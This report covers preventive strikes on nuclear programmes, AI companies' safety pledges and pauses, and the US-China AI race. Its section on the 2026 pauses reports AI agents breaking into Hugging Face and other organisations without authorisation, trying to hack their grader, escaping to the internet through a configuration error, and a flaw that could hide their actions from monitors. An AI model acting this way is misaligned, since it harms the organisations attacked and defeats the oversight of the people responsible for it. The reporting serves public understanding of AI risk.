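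Iran had many more facilities than Iraq or Syria, some of them deep underground, and its scientists already knew how to enrich uranium. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing an advanced programme may halt it for a while but can also lead the country to continue it in secret and give the attacker a false sense of security.

Iran has always said its programme is peaceful. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA and Western governments think Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. By June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent considered weapons-grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

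The attackers' own intelligence was mixed. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran threatened Israel's survival, but in March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb. Both statements could be true, because a country can get close to a bomb without deciding to build one, and a government that fears for its survival may not want to wait for that decision.

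The text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear sites. The fighting stopped two days later. *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War* (Carlin, 2026) reports that American aircraft dropped 14 bunker-buster bombs, each weighing 15 tons.

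President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but inspectors have not been able to verify this. They had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the war, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed on how inspections could resume, and inspectors saw some undamaged sites. The UN then restored its sanctions at the request of European governments, and in November Iran declared the agreement void.

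One enrichment plant is a particular worry because no inspector has ever seen it and its exact location is unconfirmed. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began first (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*).

The attacks of June 2025 did not end the fear of an Iranian bomb. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and they hit nuclear sites again, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Trump has long said the war was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. He had also promised to help Iranians protesting against their government, so preventing a bomb may not have been his only reason.

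That June the two governments signed an initial agreement under which Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States waived sanctions on Iranian oil, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement soon broke down. The Russian state agency TASS reports in *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war* that American forces resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July after accusing Iran of violating the terms on the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Washington later turned to economic pressure. In early December the American blockade continued and Iran still kept the strait closed. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

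The attacks have probably stopped work at the known sites. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them. But the IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of the enriched uranium. Grossi said in June that most people thought it was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

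Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently. It accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that both attacks followed IAEA findings. A country that expects inspections to lead to bombing has a reason to keep inspectors out. The attacks have left the attackers knowing less about what Iran is doing, which makes another preventive war easier to start if Debs and Monteiro are right that such wars depend on uncertainty. Iran's new leaders may also have concluded that only a bomb would protect them, but no public evidence shows that they have decided to build one.

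### When governments attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that governments were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies were far apart and when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. Their estimate for past violent conflict is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same number, which confirms the calculation but does not test how well the cases were chosen.

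More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. Governments seemed willing to accept serious consequences when they thought a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. The finding fits the bargaining model's prediction about large stakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the American decision on China, where officials worried about both retaliation and world opinion.

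Part of the explanation may be that the study counts plans as well as attacks. China in 1963 had fought American troops in Korea, had a highly autocratic government and opposed the United States almost everywhere. These conditions help explain why Kennedy wanted a plan, but the expected consequences could still have stopped his successor from using it. Voters' views also influence such decisions, and a count of past cases captures that influence poorly. Researchers have studied these views with survey experiments.

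Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model when a country would attack a rival's nuclear programme. The rival may be building a bomb, and the observing country sees its progress only imperfectly. If they have no agreement, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting makes sense because the programme may stall by itself, but the observer may discover the bomb too late or attack a programme that was much less advanced than it seemed.

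Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain the outcomes of most real confrontations of this kind. They also conclude, oddly, that slowing a rival's programme or watching it more closely can encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. A plausible reason is that a government that expects to see the danger in time has less need to offer its rival a deal.

These cases show how unreliable estimates of a country's progress toward a bomb can be. The CIA underestimated China's progress, and if Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel overestimated Iraq's in 1981. Begin could still have been right to fear what Iraq might do later, but that is a weaker reason to attack at once.

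### The attacks nobody tried

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts just over a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons were targeted. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, took place during wars that were already under way. One more raid adds little to the losses and risks of such a war, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a government at peace would start a war.

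Governments also attack where they expect to succeed. Osirak and the Syrian reactor were single, unfinished buildings above ground, in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their destruction is weak evidence of how well bombing would work against buried or scattered facilities, or against AI data centres. INSS, which considers both raids successful, warns that Israel's enemies have learned from them and built facilities that are harder to destroy.

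Cases of restraint have the same problem. The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme when an attack looked difficult and a Chinese bomb looked tolerable. China's later caution is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government did not attack a more reckless rival, or one whose facilities were easy to destroy.

Some of the most important cases may be missing. A government that gives up the idea of a bomb because it expects an attack may never tell anyone, so the record omits some cases in which the threat of force worked. It also omits programmes hidden so well that rivals never had the chance to consider an attack. South Africa revealed its bombs only after dismantling them.

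## AI companies that fear the technology they build

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but also that somebody would build it whatever they did, so they decided to build it themselves. Leo Szilard had responded in much the same way to his fear of a German atomic bomb, by helping the United States build one first. Israel, which feared an Iraqi bomb, instead destroyed Iraq's reactor.

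### The argument in OpenAI's founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The email became public when the two later went to court, and is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

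Altman gave no reason for thinking AI was unstoppable, and he didn't say what Google would do wrong. Musk was more specific in a 2016 email, two years after Google bought the AI company DeepMind. He feared that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do. Musk was worried about a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a different danger from losing control of the technology.

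The founders wrote the emails in private, when they had nothing to sell, which is evidence against the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. But Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who already feared AI, so he may have had another reason to emphasize the danger.

The founders did plan some safeguards. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails published by OpenAI. The bylaws would not have restricted what the laboratory built. In a June message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, however, he had suggested holding back a public letter on AI regulation until the laboratory was under way. He expected more people to support the letter by then, but waiting also meant that a new competitor would enter the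 field before any new constraints were in place.

OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and became a more conventional for-profit company in October 2025. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, it also dropped "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing for 2024. This wording is weak evidence of how carefully the company works. The need for money matters more, because investors expect products, and a company that stops to make its models safer has fewer to sell.

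### A promise to stop competing

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

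If every company made such a promise and kept it, the number of competitors would fall just when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the promise to apply, and a company near the end of a race has strong reasons to deny both. OpenAI has never announced that the promise applies to another project. OpenAI (2026) now says that five core principles guide its work, the first of them "democratization", and it is unclear how much the charter still influences its decisions.

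### Why Anthropic builds at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it. A careful company can therefore reduce the danger, including the danger from its rivals' models. It can publish its safety methods for rivals to adopt and attract talented people who care about safety, which gives other companies a reason to copy it.

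Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". Once a few recruits have named a practice, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

This argument justifies starting another AI company only if AI is coming anyway, the newcomer is more careful than the companies it might beat, and its arrival does not make the others rush so much that the benefit disappears.

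Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if one of the existing companies finishes first and 10 per cent if a newcomer does, and the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If the others don't change course, the newcomer's arrival lowers the overall risk to about 17 per cent. If the extra competition raises the others' risk to 25 per cent, the overall risk returns to 20. If the newcomer also has to hurry, and its own risk rises to 15 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 22. But if its example instead leads the others to cut their risk to 17 per cent while its own stays at 10, the overall risk falls below 15.

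Whether Anthropic has made AI safer therefore depends largely on how its rivals have responded to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer precautions as the number of teams grows, but they cannot learn from each other's example. Real companies can copy each other's safety measures, but they can also rush to keep up with each other, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

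The industry's history gives some support to the pessimists. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of DeepMind, people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each group distrusted the existing companies and became another competitor for them to worry about.

AI companies that fear the technology they build also cannot all be the most careful. The people who start such companies are likely to be the most confident in their own judgment, and some of them will be overconfident. This resembles the unilateralist's curse and Grace's example of the crowd on thin ice.

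Amodei proposes letting outsiders check AI companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But thezvi is not satisfied with the rest of Amodei's argument. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and is encouraging others to do both. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic might get much of the benefit from second place.

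Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about competition. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everybody joined it. If he would, then Anthropic keeps building mainly because of its rivals. If he would not, then Anthropic wants to build AI for its own sake, and the claim that somebody will build it anyway matters less than it seems to. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

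### The promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company cannot keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

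Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had also hoped that the industry would agree about the risks by then, but it had not. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

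Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company turned some of its harder commitments, including a demanding standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a detailed list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

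Anthropic's explanation applies its founding argument to the question of stopping. The problem is that a company could make this argument at any level of danger, as long as one rival carried on. Players in Grace's trust game need confidence in one another, and a public promise can provide some of it. By withdrawing its promise, Anthropic gave its rivals one less reason to expect restraint. However, the company had never announced a pause under the old rules, and a promise it would have broken under pressure was of little use to anyone.

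### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of the new policy, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

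On 7 August OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused "significant costs and delays" to research. Monitoring the models added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run them.

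Anthropic disclosed in late July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal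 report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

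| Company | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the warning signs about Astra |
| **Anthropic, August** | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
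| **OpenAI, September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in internal tests |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No new incident, according to Amodei |

The leaders of these companies had believed for years that AI could be very dangerous but had kept building it quickly. Four of the five decisions followed a particular break-in, escape or test result. A company does not need to fear human extinction to respond to these events. For example, a company whose software breaks into other people's computers has ordinary legal and commercial reasons to stop.

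Still, the general belief probably affected how the companies interpreted events. Amodei grants that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He took it as a warning because he expected AI to keep improving. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. OpenAI had defined its "Critical" level before it had a model that might reach it, so a test result could lead to action.

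Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a pause that came from a general belief rather than a specific event. But Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack in September as one of two things that convinced him the industry had to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

### Amodei's three steps

Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left shortly before Amodei's September essay, and that Coxon warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei links to in the essay.

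He published the essay on 12 September. He defines pacing as slowing the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, rather than halting training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

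The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Amodei says that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.
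- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed with the goal and said that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported the proposal.

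On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay supports the view that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic had also just done. But it does not resolve the worry Anthropic had raised in February, that a company might be unwilling to hold back for long while its competitors carried on.

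### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has partly kept its promise about evaluators. By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose their own reviewers.

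OpenAI announced its first group of evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Thezvi thinks both companies have done something useful but have not given the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Outside checks can find real problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this by late October.

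Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic is good evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top. But evaluators slow a company only a little, and CNA notes that AI companies present them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. A rival that copies this step may therefore still not agree to a delay. By early December the companies had not announced any shared limit on the pace of development, and the White House accord that several of them signed in September is voluntary.

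Anthropic has since gone further on its own. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, besides delaying pretraining, the company has moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work. It has also postponed the general release of some models and limited its own use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

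Outsiders can't easily tell how much this slows the company down. A few weeks before Amodei's second essay, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. Two weeks is a short wait compared with that speedup. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Its author does believe that the company moved a date, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

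### Whether holding back was costly

In February Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone might leave the field to careless rivals, yet by November it was delaying a model alone. These positions are compatible if the delay is short enough for the company to stay near the front. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, so he has some reason to call it substantial. He puts Chinese companies 6 to 12 months behind, and the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

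He made a similar claim about an earlier decision in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in saying that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, but the claim is plausible because four months is a long time in this industry.

None of this has done Anthropic obvious commercial harm. It raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the news, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed. OpenAI lost research time in August but still began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its pause.

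These pauses are weak tests of how much a company loses by holding back, because they were short and the two leading companies both slowed some of their work at around the same time. A longer delay by one company while its rivals sped up would be a better test, and part of that test may be under way. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model before January, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the safety work by then.

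## The United States and China in AI

Amodei rejected a pause in AI development partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He mainly had China in mind, and many American officials make the same argument. Its strength depends on what the winner would gain, what China is trying to do, and how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

### The case for racing

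Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence could arrive within about a decade.
2. The first country to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. If the United States holds back, China will get there first.
4. A country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to make AI safe.

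In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Aschenbrenner's claim that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a country that comes second in the race to superintelligence could lose its independence.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In a clip played on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

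These officials may not all mean a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman noted in 2024 that most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without trying to build superintelligence first. The Trump administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government has not raced consistently. An official who thought that the first superintelligence would decide who ruled the world would have little reason to sell the chips needed to build it to the only serious rival.

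### What the winner would get

Critics of racing seldom dispute that superintelligence is near. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues say that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. People who fear losing control of AI often worry because they think it is coming soon.

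The first superintelligence might not give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think the owner's military power would have to rise suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual rise or interfere with it. The superintelligence would also have to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by finding its submarines or stopping its missiles. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by two of those colleagues, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for the view that spies could make any advantage short-lived.

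Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments know this and mainly want to survive. They argue that a country would still have to get past three dangers to win.

One risk of racing to build superintelligence is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack first. It might hold back if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. But the case for racing depends on governments understanding what superintelligence could do. A project that large would also be hard to hide, and a rival that thinks it can win is probably close enough to win.

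Another danger is losing control of the technology, because one that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. It would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and Katzke and Futerman think the danger of losing control would be greatest then.

The third danger is that superintelligence would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, even if the government kept control of it. In the United States, where protecting democracy was a reason to race, those people could use that power to end it.

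Supporters of racing can argue that even a lead that isn't decisive would be worth having. An economy and an army several years ahead of China's would be valuable, and China would be less likely to start a war over such a lead than over a decisive one. But a smaller lead also justifies less risk. An American official who cites the threat of total defeat to justify cutting corners cannot consistently assume that China will react as if little were at stake.

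The danger of war may also be low for now. Rendall and colleagues think leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. The danger would grow if both governments came to believe what Aschenbrenner believes. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, gives them another reason to fight.

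Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust game. They think inspections could assure each side that the other had stopped, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the ordinary economy. That separation looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and use the same kinds of chips for products and research. Inspectors would therefore have to tell a dangerous training run from a commercial one, which is much harder than finding a secret laboratory.

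### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's premise about safety is partly right, because a country in second place has no lead to give up for the sake of safety, even if it wants to be careful.

But building a lead uses up time that could go to safety. Rendall and colleagues, again drawing on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that a race would take money and researchers away from making AI do what people want. It would also encourage secrecy, so fewer outsiders could point out mistakes. A lead makes AI safer only if the country gains more time by getting ahead than it loses by rushing, and its leaders then agree to slow down.

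The United States already has a lead in AI, but its government has so far not ordered a slowdown. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the country was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that it was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A later president might decide differently, or Trump might if the danger became more obvious.

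Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could give away its safety research, which it could do without being ahead. No government wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has an interest in sharing methods for controlling it. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons.

### Whether China is racing

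American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan shows that China wanted a leading AI industry, but not necessarily that it was trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

American companies soon found the idea of a race useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, concludes in work quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story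 of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article draws on a separate paper that he and its author wrote together.

He describes where the story came from, but the story could be true even if it serves American companies. China's statements and actions are better evidence, and most of them suggest that it has different goals.

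In November 2025 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set rules and make AI a "public good", as reported in Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Irene Zhang, speaking in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, thought Xi aimed much of the Shanghai speech at countries whose support China is trying to win.

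The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that China may not be trying to win a decisive advantage in AI. Most publish their best models for anyone to download, and about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A government seeking such an advantage would probably want to keep its best models to itself. It would also want every advanced chip it could get, yet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200. He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry instead, and was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

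Some observers call China's AI strategy "fast follow". The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chips over about ten years. In the meantime, China would accept models a year or two behind the American ones and put them to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. According to the post, the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, because such a gap would alarm them more if they did.

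Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 convinced Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, that AGI was a good bet. One source said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from copying other companies' models, partly because he thought copying would make it hard to overtake them. If these accounts are right, American progress has shaped Chinese ambitions, much as American hydrogen bomb research influenced the Soviet programme.

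China is probably not racing in the way Aschenbrenner describes, but it could follow the United States closely and obtain a dangerous technology soon after it does. The premise that China would get superintelligence first is therefore weak, though it is reasonable to fear that China would have something similar a few months later. How much those months matter depends on whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage.

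### The size of the lead

Most measurements put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds an average gap of about seven months. An analysis of the downsides of slowing down, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses six to seven months. Its author suspects the real gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models private for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

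80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, as saying the lead was only "six to nine months" and that "every month counts". Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a lower estimate of three to six months.

| Source | How far China is behind | How far behind it would be without following American work |
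|---|---|---|
| **Hindustan Times** | 3–6 months | Almost twice as far |
| **ChinaTalk** | 6–7 months | 13–14 months |
| **80,000 Hours** | About 6.5 months | No estimate |
| **Sacks** | 6–9 months | No estimate |
| **Amodei** | 6–12 months | No estimate |
| **Trump** | At least 12 months, perhaps 18 or 24 | No estimate |

Estimates of what China could do by itself start from computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It thinks that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of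 another.

Distillation can work very well. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Chinese companies also use it on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, so the 6.5-month figure for it is very uncertain.

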